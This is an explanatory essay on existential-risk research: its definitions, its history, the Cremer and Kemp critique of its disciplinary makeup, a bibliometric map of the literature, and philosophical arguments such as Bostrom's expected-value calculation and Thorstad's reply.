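# The disciplines behind existential-risk research and the expertise it lacks

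## What is existential-risk research, and what does its disciplinary makeup mean?

Existential-risk research is the study of how humanity might go extinct or suffer a catastrophe from which it never recovers. Researchers work on nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions and artificial intelligence. They try to judge how likely each is to end human civilisation for good, and they advise governments and donors on what to do about it. The field, which many of them call existential-risk studies, is small. It took shape in the early 2000s, and its two best-known university centres opened in Oxford and Cambridge.

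Some existential-risk researchers have since objected that the group doing the work is too narrow. They say that philosophers, economists, mathematicians and computer scientists built the field and gave only a minor role to disaster research, anthropology, history, political science and area studies (research on one country or region through its language, history and politics). Whether they are right depends partly on what counts as an existential risk, which researchers have never fully agreed on.

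### Existential and global catastrophic risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "existential risk". *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal), and reserves the term for those that are both global and terminal. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This excludes disasters from which humanity could recover. He classed a conventional world war as endurable, and judged that a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be an existential risk either, though it might be terminal for the cities hit.

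Eleven years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) revised the wording to define an existential risk as one that threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or "the permanent and ...". The word "desirable" makes the definition evaluative, which Bostrom accepted. He wrote that nobody can say how serious a risk is without first choosing a standard of value. He also listed four ways humanity could fail: it could go extinct too early, stagnate forever, develop in a hopelessly flawed way, or flourish for a time and then ruin itself. All four refer to "technological maturity", meaning economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible level. "Humanity" here means intelligent life that began on Earth, including any successors to *Homo sapiens*, and Bostrom thought that permanently closing off the chance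 to transform human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's long term potential" (quoted in Sundaram and Mani, 2025, *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*). In *The Precipice* (2020), he argues that technology has given humanity the power to destroy itself while its wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all". Maheshwari, in a review of the book, *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, explains that a pandemic with many survivors could still combine with other failures to cause a permanent collapse.

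Ord deliberately leaves "potential" undefined. He proposes that humanity first reduce the risks to a very low level and only then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient discussion of what its potential is. In *Democratising Risk*, the critique at the center of much of the present dispute, Cremer and Kemp (2021) object that nobody can tell whether humanity's potential is safe before deciding what it consists of. They grant that a few outcomes, such as extinction, hardly need the discussion.

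Which threats count as existential depends on the definition. Cremer and Kemp imagine people living sustainably and fairly for the next billion years without major technological progress. If existential risk means only extinction, this scenario doesn't qualify. Bostrom's 2013 definition classes it as permanent stagnation, in the same category as extinction through nuclear war. Under Ord's definition, the answer depends on what human potential consists of. In a 2015 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, the philosopher Émile Torres observed that the literature more often used the term for extinction alone, without reference to potential, as the Cambridge centre's website then did.

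The definition also affects which expertise looks relevant. Biologists and atmospheric scientists can help determine whether anyone would survive a given disaster. Historians and archaeologists have evidence on whether the survivors could rebuild. Whether a society that never rebuilt would have lost anything of value is an ethical question.

"Global catastrophic risk" is a wider category than existential risk, and the proposed thresholds for it have risen. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed, wrote on its page for a 2008 book that an earthquake that killed 10,000 people would not count, but an influenza pandemic that killed 10 million people or cost 10 trillion dollars would. In 2016 the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation, set the threshold at a tenth of the world's population, which today means more than 800 million deaths. Kemp and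 co-authors raised it to a quarter in 2022 to separate unprecedented catastrophes from those that people have lived through, like the Black Death. Sundaram and Mani, who report these proposals, call the 2008 and 2016 figures arbitrary. At the highest estimate, the 1918 influenza killed 100 million people, which is ten times the 2008 threshold but, at 5.4% of the world's population, below the later two.

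The death of a tenth of humanity has become the usual shorthand for a global catastrophe, and researchers generally treat existential risks as the most extreme global catastrophic risks. This doesn't fit every case, because a peaceful and permanent stagnation could be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition even though it would kill nobody.

### How the field formed

Physicists worried about the end of the world well before philosophers organised its study. Some of those who built the first atomic bomb feared that testing it might ignite the atmosphere. This turned out to be physically impossible, but Bostrom counts it as the first man-made existential risk because nobody at the time could be sure. During the Cold War, scientists campaigned through the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, with its Doomsday Clock, and through the Union of Concerned Scientists.

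According to Sundaram and Mani, who draw on a history by SJ Beard and Torres, these campaigners typically began with one event and followed a single chain of consequences, such as from nuclear war to firestorms, soot in the stratosphere and famine. Critics now blame the philosophers' dominance for analysis that starts from the hazard and neglects the society it strikes. But this kind of analysis predates the philosophers' involvement, which complicates that explanation.

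According to Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, the scattered worries were brought together by a group of transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome human biological limits. They feared that uncontrolled artificial intelligence would destroy both the future they wanted and the human species. Bostrom's 2002 paper, written in Yale's philosophy department, gave the subject its vocabulary.

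Earlier studies had single authors, among them the philosopher John Leslie, the astronomer Martin Rees and the judge Richard Posner. In 2008 Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited a collective volume, *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In his review, Baum (2009) counted 25 authors and 22 chapters and welcomed the near-complete range of risks. The Oxford Martin School's notice of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) lists subjects from natural catastrophes and nuclear war to totalitarianism and social collapse, so the field included social and political subjects from early on. A review in the journal *Disaster Prevention and Management*, also titled *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2009), remarked that people in the hazards field get used to thinking about the unthinkable, "but maybe not to the same extent" as the book's contributors.

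The Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005. Sundaram and Mani date the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, where they work, to 2011. Independent bodies followed, including the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Future of Life Institute. Over the same period, a main source of the field's funds and recruits came to be effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find where money and work do the most good. Many of its members adopted longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter greatly. Some hold the strong version, that those effects usually matter most.

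More disciplines have since joined the field. Sundaram and Mani describe a recent wave of work that treats catastrophe as a property of connected systems and relies on methods such as horizon scanning, in which groups of experts collect and rank early signs of threats. The Oxford institute closed in 2024, so criticism of the field published before then describes a partly different set of institutions.

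### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp were working in the field when they published their critique, Cremer at the Oxford institute and Kemp at the Cambridge centre. They call the field's founding outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and define it as a combination of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Transhumanism is the view that exploring forms of life beyond the present human one has value. Total utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total wellbeing, no matter who enjoys it or when.

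If wellbeing simply adds up, and if advanced technology could support vast numbers of lives better than any today, then nearly all the value that could ever exist lies in a technologically mature future. On this argument, losing that future would be an existential catastrophe, and preventing the loss becomes an overwhelming duty, which on Cremer and Kemp's account extends to exceptional measures. Comparisons with other good causes usually use expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. When the future at stake is large enough, even a tiny cut in the probability of losing it can outweigh enormous benefits to people alive now.

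"Techno-utopian" is the critics' label, and no school of researchers uses it for itself. Cremer and Kemp present it as an ideal type, a simplified model that real texts match to different degrees. They compare it with capitalism, a word that remains useful although no two capitalist countries are alike. The comparison is fair, but it means that an author who rejects one of the model's three parts does not refute it, and it is hard to say how many people in the field hold the outlook. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom declined to settle which moral theory is correct and worked from a simplified set of assumptions. Ord offers reasons to prevent extinction that do not depend on utilitarianism, such as obligations between generations. Cremer and Kemp accept that such reasons support concern about extinction, but reply that they do not lead to strong longtermism.

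The techno-utopian outlook also doesn't simply reflect what philosophers believe. In a survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories, including utilitarianism, that judge acts by their results. A department of philosophers chosen at random would probably not produce the techno-utopian approach. The claim that philosophers dominate the field is therefore separate from the claim that techno-utopians do.

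### What "disciplinary makeup" can mean

People who argue about the field's disciplinary makeup often mean different things by it. The most obvious sense is training, or what researchers studied before they entered the field. Cremer and Kemp use this sense when they write that the field is "at the highest levels dominated by analytic moral philosophers", meaning those in the English-speaking tradition that prizes exact definitions and explicit argument. They give no head count, and their remark concerns only the field's leading figures.

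Researchers' disciplines don't necessarily show which methods they use, because a person trained in one discipline can work with the tools of another. According to Beard and Hobson, the founders' legacy lies in the field's methods, and much of the research still rests on consequentialism and on Bayesian epistemology, which treats beliefs as probabilities that evidence should raise or lower. An engineer who reasons this way broadens the field's mix of academic backgrounds but not its methods.

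Citations show which literatures researchers read and build on. Cremer and Kemp report that by May 2021 Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers had 1,046 citations combined, while a 2018 paper that proposed studying vulnerability and exposure alongside hazards had 24. The comparison is imperfect, as they acknowledge, because the older of Bostrom's papers had sixteen more years to be cited.

Makeup can also refer to the people whom funders and policymakers consult. Cremer and Kemp note that Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, had given the Oxford institute more than $14 million, that Boris Johnson cited Ord while he was British prime minister, and that a report by the UN Secretary-General took up the idea of existential risk. The field also has contact with disaster specialists. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council commissioned Sundaram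 and Mani's review as a basic introduction to global catastrophic risks.

These senses can give different answers about the same field. Sundaram and Mani found that the publication database Scopus classifies most papers on existential risk as social science, while Cremer and Kemp see moral philosophers at the top of the field. Both can be right, because Scopus classifies publications, not their authors' degrees or influence.

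### Four claims in the critics' charge

The critics' case combines four claims, and evidence for one does not establish the next:

1. A few disciplines dominate existential-risk research.
2. The field sidelined other disciplines that had something to offer.
3. This mix skewed the analysis towards abstract scenarios and away from social vulnerability and institutions.
4. The skew made the field's conclusions wrong.

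Researchers can test whether certain disciplines dominate existential-risk research by counting degrees, methods, citations or invitations to advise, as long as they specify which they are counting. It is harder to prove that the field has sidelined other disciplines. An absence of anthropologists might mean that existential-risk researchers ignored them or turned them away, or that few anthropologists wanted to join. Cremer and Kemp argue that the best-known texts overlook the literature on disaster risk. This is evidence that existential-risk researchers neglected that literature, but it doesn't establish whether anyone shut disaster researchers out.

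To show that the field's mix of disciplines skewed its analysis, a critic has to compare how different disciplines treat the same catastrophe and rule out other causes, such as Cold War scientists' habit of starting with the hazard. Defenders can concede that the analysis is abstract and reply that a more speculative method may suit the subject. Bostrom argued in 2002 that humanity cannot learn about extinction by trial and error, so experience with ordinary disasters may be a poor guide.

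A field's skewed makeup does not show that its conclusions are wrong. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge a similar point when they write that we cannot tell whether a moral view is true from how few people share it. Estimates of volcanic risk show how easily critics can mistake a skew for an error. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a volcanic eruption this century at about 1 in 10,000. Mani and the volcanologist Michael Cassidy argued in 2022 that the chance of an eruption large enough to threaten civilisation is as high as 1 in 6, and Sundaram and Mani describe Ord's figure as an underestimate that could drain money from preparedness. But Ord was estimating the chance of a permanent loss of humanity's potential, whereas Cassidy and Mani were estimating how often very large eruptions happen, so both numbers could be correct. To show that Ord's is too low, a critic would need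 evidence about what happens after the eruption and how often societies fail to recover from a shock of that size.

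## Which disciplines produce the research, and which are thin in it?

*The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) presents the first systematic map of existential-risk research. It collects the publications that use the field's two main terms and groups them by the works they cite. The map is good evidence of what researchers study and read, but weaker evidence of their training.

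### How Jehn and colleagues mapped the literature

On 3 July 2024 the team searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly works, and found 3,437 documents with "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" in the title, abstract or, where available, full text. Other catalogues give much smaller numbers. Sundaram and Mani found 455 documents for "existential risk" and 131 for "global catastrophic risk" in Scopus, and 244 and 76 in Web of Science. Any estimate of a share of the field therefore depends on the catalogue used.

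Jehn and colleagues then used bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same works. They divided the weight of each shared reference by the number of times it is cited in the dataset, so that widely cited works counted less.

Suppose an article on volcanic winters and an article on farming seaweed both cite Bostrom's 2002 paper, which 200 documents in the dataset cite, and a specialist study of crop failure, which only four cite. The shared reference to Bostrom adds 1/200, or 0.005, to the strength of the link between the two articles, and the crop study adds 1/4, or 0.25, for a total of 0.255. An essay on transhumanism that shares only the Bostrom reference with them has a link of 0.005 to each. Software that looks for tightly linked groups will probably put the two food articles together and the essay somewhere else.

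The team discarded documents that shared no references with the main group, documents that shared only one, and clusters of five documents or fewer. All nine authors then read the titles and abstracts in the remaining clusters, and they removed eight clusters that most of them judged irrelevant. Some of these used "existential risk" in quite another sense, for example about a patient's illness. Closer reading removed three more small clusters. This left 1,105 documents, a little under a third of the original set, in ten clusters:

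| Cluster | What its documents discuss |
|---|---|
| Foundations | Definitions, classifications, ways to estimate rare risks, longtermism, space settlement |
| Artificial intelligence | Dangers of advanced AI, doubts about those dangers, near-term harms, the moral status of digital minds |
| Climate change | Routes from warming to catastrophe, security, the risks of emergency responses |
| Governance | Models of global governance, innovation, the control of solar geoengineering |
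| Pandemics | COVID-19, the history of epidemics, diseases that pass from animals to people |
| Transhumanism | Moral enhancement, longer lifespans, genetic engineering |
| Reasoning and risk | Cognitive biases, science fiction's influence, unpredictable events |
| Global resilience and food security | Food supply after the loss of sunlight or electricity, island refuges |
| Risk management and mitigation | Interacting crises, supply chains, lessons from past hazards |
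| Emerging biotechnologies, emerging futures | Synthetic biology, misuse of research, artificial life |

These clusters group research by subject, so one cluster can include several disciplines. The governance cluster contains work on international law, citizens' assemblies and engineering. The AI cluster includes arguments about legal personhood and military strategy, so its size does not measure how many computer scientists work in the field.

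Some documents in the clusters also belong to the field only loosely. Most texts in the pandemics cluster use "existential risk" as a general phrase for grave danger. One is a history of the face mask that goes back to the Manchurian plague of 1910–1911. Jehn and colleagues observe that researchers in many fields bring up existential risk only as a discussion point. The exception is the food-security cluster, whose authors drew directly on the foundational texts.

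### From philosophy and governance to AI and food

Between 2000 and 2010, the foundations and governance clusters made up a larger share of the literature than they do now. Jehn and colleagues describe a field that began with "a narrow set of more philosophical discussions" and gradually moved into more specific topics. The annual total was still only about ten documents in 2010, compared with more than 150 in 2023, so a handful of authors could determine each cluster's share in the early years.

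Governance was prominent in the field from the beginning, and its share has fallen steadily since. This complicates the idea that philosophers started the field and that the study of institutions arrived later. However, the governance cluster is mixed, and its most common theme is solar geoengineering, so the figures do not show that political scientists were once numerous and then left.

AI now accounts for about a quarter of publications in a typical year, and climate change is a close second. Papers in nearly all the other clusters discuss AI to some extent. The foundations cluster shares more references with the AI and climate clusters than with any others, and Jehn and colleagues attribute the overlap partly to early scholars' interest in advanced AI.

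Most of the smaller clusters share more references with one another than with the foundations cluster. Their authors apparently cite the founding papers for a definition and then rely on other literature. Food security is again the exception. The field also has no journal of its own, which divides it further. *Futures* is among the most common outlets overall, but its articles are concentrated in the foundations cluster, while those in *AI & Society* belong to the AI and reasoning clusters.

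A few people write a large part of this literature. The two most prolific authors are Seth Baum, a geographer by training, and the engineer David Denkenberger. Many of the others near the top work on food security, where a small group has written most of the documents. Jehn and colleagues place many of the most prolific authors at four organisations:

- the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe
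- the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute
- the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), in Cambridge
- the Future of Humanity Institute, in Oxford

The same study estimates that about 75% of authors are men and that researchers in the United States and the United Kingdom contribute around 60% of publications.

### Nuclear war, great-power conflict and ecosystems

The most surprising gap is nuclear war. It does not form a cluster, although it could kill people on a global scale and scientists have studied it for about as long as they have studied human-caused climate change. Jehn and colleagues found only a few connected papers. In one, from 2018, Pearce and Denkenberger calculated how many nuclear weapons a country needs for deterrence and argued that 100 would be enough. Authors in the food-security cluster also cite nuclear war as a reason to study famine, but the war itself is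 not their subject.

Specialists outside the field have produced detailed work on nuclear war. In 2019, Coupe and co-authors simulated the climate after a nuclear war, and in 2022 Xia and co-authors used the results to estimate the effects on food. Neither paper was part of the dataset. Policymakers also divide their attention differently. In a 2020 study cited by Jehn and colleagues, Boyd and Wilson searched the United Nations digital library for mentions of existential hazards and found that 69% of them concerned nuclear war.

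The missing cluster in the citation data means that most research on nuclear war has few references in common with the rest of the field. The field's institutes do study the subject, and Sundaram and Mani list nuclear risks among the most common areas at organisations devoted to existential risk.

Research on great-power conflict is even thinner. Jehn and colleagues found no document that explicitly examined war between major powers as a global catastrophic risk. Conflict does come up in papers about climate change and nuclear weapons, and the governance cluster includes a proposal for a universal peace treaty to stop states from using a superintelligent AI in war. The causes of great-power war are a central subject of political science and international relations, and Jehn and colleagues point to those disciplines for the missing research.

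Sepasspour's 2023 literature review, cited by Jehn and colleagues, found ecosystem collapse among the hazards that existential-risk researchers most often list, but far fewer have studied it in depth as an existential risk. Jehn and colleagues' dataset includes some work on planetary boundaries, the proposed safe limits for human pressure on the Earth, and they knew of a few other studies that their method had missed. They suggest that both nuclear war and ecosystem collapse had established research communities before existential-risk research began.

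Climate change has a large cluster of its own, but according to the review, it mostly represents existential-risk researchers thinking about climate change, with less from climate researchers thinking about global catastrophe. The economics of catastrophic climate change is largely absent, although the Stern Review of 2006 explicitly considered human extinction.

History and anthropology are harder to find because the clusters are based on topics. Historical examples are common in the pandemics and foundations clusters, where authors use them as background or as a source of lessons. No cluster formed around historical research itself, anthropology or area studies. The literature on societal collapse has few explicit links to existential-risk research, and Jehn and colleagues recommend using more quantitative history.

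### What the search leaves out

Jehn and colleagues searched for two English phrases, so their review covers only literature that uses them. A virologist who evaluates a vaccine may be trying to prevent a global catastrophe without using either phrase. The review also missed a 2024 study by Jehn and co-authors on how seaweed could feed people after a nuclear war, because the study uses neither phrase.

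For *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning* (2019), Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues had 51 participants assess the relevance of 10,001 publications, and trained a neural network on such judgements to screen new publications each month. CSER, which hosts the bibliography, asks that a publication deal with a global risk that could kill roughly 10 million people or more, cause human extinction or bring down civilisation, but does not require particular phrases. The bibliography can therefore include work by nuclear strategists or epidemiologists who have never heard of the field.

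The wider search brings in more irrelevant material. In an example on CSER's *Machine Learning* page, the model selects 1,278 publications, of which only about 307 are likely to be relevant, so people still have to check them. Jehn and colleagues found the same general growth in this manually checked collection as in their own data. This agreement makes the growth more credible but does not confirm each cluster's share.

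About half of the documents that Jehn and colleagues retrieved had no connection to the main group. Some had incomplete or missing reference lists in OpenAlex, but most cited different literature. This is a serious limitation for a study of missing disciplines. An anthropologist who writes about extinction and mainly cites other anthropologists will share few references with someone who cites Bostrom and Ord, so the method may drop her article.

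The team searched the unconnected documents by hand for relevant work and found Cremer and Kemp's critique, another by Schuster and Woods from 2021, a chapter by Belfield on societal collapse, and a book by Taylor that places existential risk within peace and conflict studies. The review discusses these texts, but the cluster counts leave them out. The counts therefore probably understate work from disciplines with their own reading lists. They may also understate the field's conceptual work, because most of the unconnected documents belonged with the foundations texts, and many were books.

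Much AI research never reaches an academic catalogue. Technical researchers often publish on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for work on making advanced AI safe, and general discussion of catastrophic risk appears on the Effective Altruism Forum. Kirchner and co-authors collected AI research from many sources in 2022 and found only a small fraction of it in traditional academic outlets. If Jehn and colleagues had been able to count this work, AI's share would probably have been well above a quarter.

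The researchers also had a stake in the subject. Jehn's team includes two people from ALLFED and three from CSER, including Kemp, who co-wrote the critique that their data help to test. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the field, paid for the study. The team's knowledge of the field helped them sort relevant documents from irrelevant ones, but outsiders might have sorted them differently. The team published its code and data, so others can repeat the analysis with a different selection of documents.

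### Do moral philosophers dominate "at the highest levels"?

Whether Cremer and Kemp were right about analytic moral philosophers depends on what "the highest levels" means.

Citations give the claim some support if it is about influence. Jehn and colleagues found the same three works most prominent by both citation count and OpenAlex's relevance score: Bostrom's 2002 paper, the 2008 volume he edited with Ćirković, and Ord's *The Precipice*. On that basis, they name Bostrom, Ord and Ćirković as the most influential researchers to date. Bostrom and Ord are philosophers, and Ćirković is an astronomer. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the dangers of AI, has more citations than any of the three works.

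Cremer and Kemp name four popular books that brought the techno-utopian approach to a wide public. Philosophers also wrote three of these, *Superintelligence*, *The Precipice* and *What We Owe the Future*, and the physicist Max Tegmark wrote the fourth, *Life 3.0*.

These measures cover only a few very successful texts and don't separate moral philosophy from other philosophy. *Superintelligence*, for example, is largely about what advanced AI might do and how people could control it. A climate scientist who cites Bostrom for a definition also adds to his citation count without adopting his ethics or his method.

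The claim fits poorly if "the highest levels" means the people who publish most. Baum and Denkenberger did not train as moral philosophers, and many of the other most prolific researchers study the food supply. But output is a poor measure of authority. Jehn and colleagues note that the most prolific authors need not have the most impact, and a researcher could write dozens of papers on emergency food without having any say over which risks the field prioritizes.

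Cremer and Kemp may have meant the people who run the institutes. Bostrom directed the Oxford institute, which fits their claim. Their account of the field's funding also gives an important place to people from the technology industry, including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Cambridge centre. Testing the claim properly would require recording the degrees of directors and senior researchers at each institute in 2021. Neither Cremer and Kemp nor Jehn and colleagues did this, and OpenAlex cannot substitute for it because it generally records an author's university but not the institute within it.

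Sundaram and Mani explain that very few institutions use the field's two terms to describe themselves, which makes it hard to count researchers or identify their specialisms. Counting only the institutes that do use them would favour the founding group. The field would look far more diverse if the count included every nuclear-policy or pandemic centre, but many of the people counted would not consider themselves existential-risk researchers.

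On the available evidence, philosophers have had outsized influence on the field's best-known ideas. It is much less clear that they held most of its senior posts, and they do not dominate its research output.

### How far has the field diversified since 2021?

The field's range of subjects had mostly widened before Cremer and Kemp published. According to Jehn and colleagues, research has been spread fairly evenly across the clusters since about 2010. Food security emerged as a subject in 2015, and work on pandemics jumped in 2020 while the other clusters stayed level or shrank.

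Since then the proportions have changed only slightly, with what Jehn and colleagues call "some more diversification" in the last few years. Organisations other than the founding institutes have begun to produce research. After the US Congress passed a law on global catastrophic risk in 2022, the research organisation RAND published an assessment in 2024 of six dangers, including nuclear war, pandemics, supervolcanoes and AI. Among organisations that focus explicitly on the field, however, the main ones were mostly those Sundaram and co-authors had listed in 2022.

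The data end in July 2024, three months after the Oxford institute closed, so they cannot show how the closure affected the mix of disciplines. A wider range of subjects also cannot show whether the field's outlook has changed. When Cremer and Kemp republished their paper in 2024, its highlights still described the field as "currently dominated" by the techno-utopian approach.

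## How did analytic philosophy become the founding method, and how does it work?

The philosophers who shaped existential-risk research brought the methods of analytic philosophy to it. An analytic philosopher typically defines a term, invents a simple case that isolates one consideration, and works out what anyone who accepts the premises must also accept. This takes no laboratory, archive or fieldwork, so individuals could apply it to human extinction long before the subject had funders or institutes. The field's standard argument developed from the first influential case through the work of three philosophers.

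### From Parfit to Bostrom

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the Oxford moral philosopher Derek Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between the 99% war and extinction was very much greater.

Parfit's answer makes sense if most of what extinction destroys lies in the future. If only the number of deaths mattered, he would be wrong, because going from peace to a war that kills 99% of people causes 99 times as many deaths as going from that war to extinction. Bostrom quotes the passage in his 2013 paper and adopts Parfit's reasoning that the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years and that civilisation began only a few thousand years ago.

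Parfit's comparison assumes that the survivors of the 99% war continue human history. If they died out or never rebuilt, the two wars would have much the same outcome. The thought experiment shows why recovery matters, but it offers no evidence about whether people would recover. Not everyone shares its moral conclusion, either. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey by Schubert and co-authors in which lay people's intuitions matched the experts' arguments only in certain contexts and depended heavily on the wording.

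The Canadian philosopher John Leslie wrote a book about human extinction, *The End of the World* (1996). He surveyed threats from war and disease to physics experiments, asked why anyone should want human history to continue, and defended an argument that humanity will probably end sooner than we think. Bostrom took up all these themes in 2002, introducing the term "existential risk" and a classification of such risks.

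In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that a utilitarian should put reducing existential risk ahead of settling space sooner. Every year of delay forfeits an enormous number of possible lives, but because galaxies last for billions of years, these are only a small fraction of the total, whereas extinction forfeits them all. He concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. His 2013 paper combined this argument with Parfit's comparison.

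### Definitions that decide what belongs on the list

A philosopher who stipulates a definition says how she will use a word, whatever other people mean by it. Bostrom did this with "existential risk" and with "risk" itself. He counts a danger as a risk when a reasonable person with the available evidence cannot rule it out. In his example, a cave is unsafe if you can't tell whether a hungry lion is inside, even if the cave turns out to be empty.

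This lets researchers consider dangers that have never occurred, but it also leads them to consider some very strange ones. In 2002 Bostrom listed ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, roughly from most to least likely in his view. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, then nuclear war, then the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and someone shuts it down. He ranked this above engineered pathogens, asteroids and runaway global warming, although he offered the order only as a basis for discussion. He had an argument that the simulation hypothesis deserved a significant probability, and thought it would be dishonest to leave it out until someone refuted the argument. A researcher who started from past disasters would have had no reason to include it.

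"Maxipok", a rule that Bostrom proposed in 2002 and restated in 2013, also depends heavily on definitions. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. A world that loses half its population but avoids extinction therefore counts as OK, just as a world at peace does. Bostrom called maxipok a rule of thumb and accepted that people have other moral aims. Someone who applied it strictly would ignore the difference between those two worlds, except where that difference affected the chance of a later existential catastrophe.

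### What we can infer from being here

Observation selection effects are distortions in evidence that arise because only some situations contain anyone to observe them. For example, nobody can look back on the extinction of their own species. Even if most planets with life suffered a fatal disaster before intelligence evolved, every intelligent observer would live on a planet that had escaped. Bostrom therefore warned in 2002 that our survival so far is poor evidence that life on Earth is resilient.

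This selection effect gives philosophers a limited reason to distrust the historical record. It mainly hides disasters that would have left no observers. It barely affects the record of famines, epidemics and eruptions that people survived, so it doesn't justify ignoring the researchers who study them. Bostrom argued in 2013 that natural hazards are unlikely to end humanity this century because it has survived them for so long, though he conceded in a note that selection effects weaken this argument.

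The physicist Brandon Carter proposed the doomsday argument, and Leslie defended it with a thought experiment. Three people receive emeralds in one century, and 5,000 receive them in a later century. You have an emerald but don't know which century you are in. If every recipient bets on the later one, 5,000 win and three lose, so you should bet on it too. Leslie thought we should reason about our place in human history the same way, as if someone had picked us at random from everyone who will ever live.

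Suppose that about 100 billion people have been born, and that the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. A random member of the smaller group is 1,000 times as likely to have your exact place in the order of births. Someone who initially gave the smaller total a probability of 1% should therefore raise it to about 91%.

Critics reply that a world with 1,000 times as many people also gives you 1,000 times as many chances to exist. If your existence is evidence for the larger world, the two factors cancel and the probability returns to 1%. Bostrom thought the argument might be sound in theory, but that our situation did not meet its conditions. Philosophers still disagree about which group we should treat ourselves as a random sample from, and no observation of actual hazards can settle that.

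### Bostrom's calculation, step by step

The most influential of the field's philosophical arguments uses expected value. In 2013 Bostrom assumed that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it makes no difference when a life occurs or whether the person already exists. His most cautious version includes only biological humans on Earth:

1. One billion people live on Earth at any time for one billion years. This makes 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ years of life.
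2. At roughly 100 years per life, that is 10¹⁶ lives, or ten million billion.
3. Someone reduces existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point. As a probability, this is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸.
4. The expected benefit is 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or 100 million.

Bostrom states the benefit as at least a hundred times the value of a million lives, or 100 million lives. This figure follows from his inputs.

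He then allows for space settlement and minds that run on computers, which raises the potential to 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He gives this estimate only a 1% chance of being correct, which leaves an expected 10⁵⁰ lives. Next he supposes a risk reduction of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. The product is 10³⁰ lives, but Bostrom states it as a hundred billion times a billion, or 10²⁰, which is too low by a factor of ten billion.

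In the same passage, Bostrom also wrongly equates 10⁵⁴ years of computer-based life with 10⁷¹ computing operations. At his own rate of 10¹⁷ operations per second for a human brain, the total should be about 3 × 10⁷⁸. He seems to have forgotten to convert years into seconds. The 10⁵⁴ years fit his other inputs, so the error doesn't affect the number of lives.

Correcting these two mistakes does not weaken the conclusion, since the correct benefit is even larger. But a calculation that can be wrong by a factor of ten billion without changing the conclusion is a poor guide to how much a particular project achieves. Bostrom acknowledged something similar when he wrote that changing some of his astronomical inputs by a few orders of magnitude would matter little. The argument depends on the premises that the value of future lives adds up and that there could be a vast number of such lives.

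### Thorstad on the size of the benefit

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, disputes how many of those lives we can expect. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he points out that people who survive this century still have to survive all the later ones. If the danger stays high, humanity probably won't last long enough for that many people to live.

His simplest model gives every century the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + …, which adds up to *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Suppose we reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave the risk in later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, counting the century itself and the expected future after it, so the gain is *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

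The answer does not depend on the risk *r*. Even if we eliminated all of this century's risk, we would gain only the value of one century. In this model, a pessimist who thinks extinction is likely has no more reason to work on preventing it than an optimist, if both can cut the risk by the same fraction.

Bostrom's cautious calculation gives far fewer expected lives saved if we add a constant risk per century. He described estimates of 10–20% for this century as fairly typical. At 10% per century, humanity lasts ten centuries on average, which means 10¹⁰ lives if the population is one billion, as he assumed. Reducing the risk by 10⁻⁸ then saves 100 expected lives, compared with 100 million in the original. The table shows this result and the effects of two other changes to his inputs.

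| Assumption | Expected lives saved by cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|
| Bostrom's: one billion people for a billion years | 100 million |
| The risk is 10% in every century | 100 |
| There is a 1% chance of Bostrom's long future, and otherwise a 10% risk in every century | About 1 million |
| Only the roughly 8 billion people alive today count | About 80 |

Defenders usually reply that the risk will not stay constant. They think humanity is in a "time of perils" and will be much safer if it survives. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom gave three reasons to expect this: no single disaster could destroy many independent space colonies, a mature civilisation would have few dangerous technologies left to discover, and superintelligent advisers would foresee threats. Even a small chance that he is right restores much of the benefit, as the table shows.

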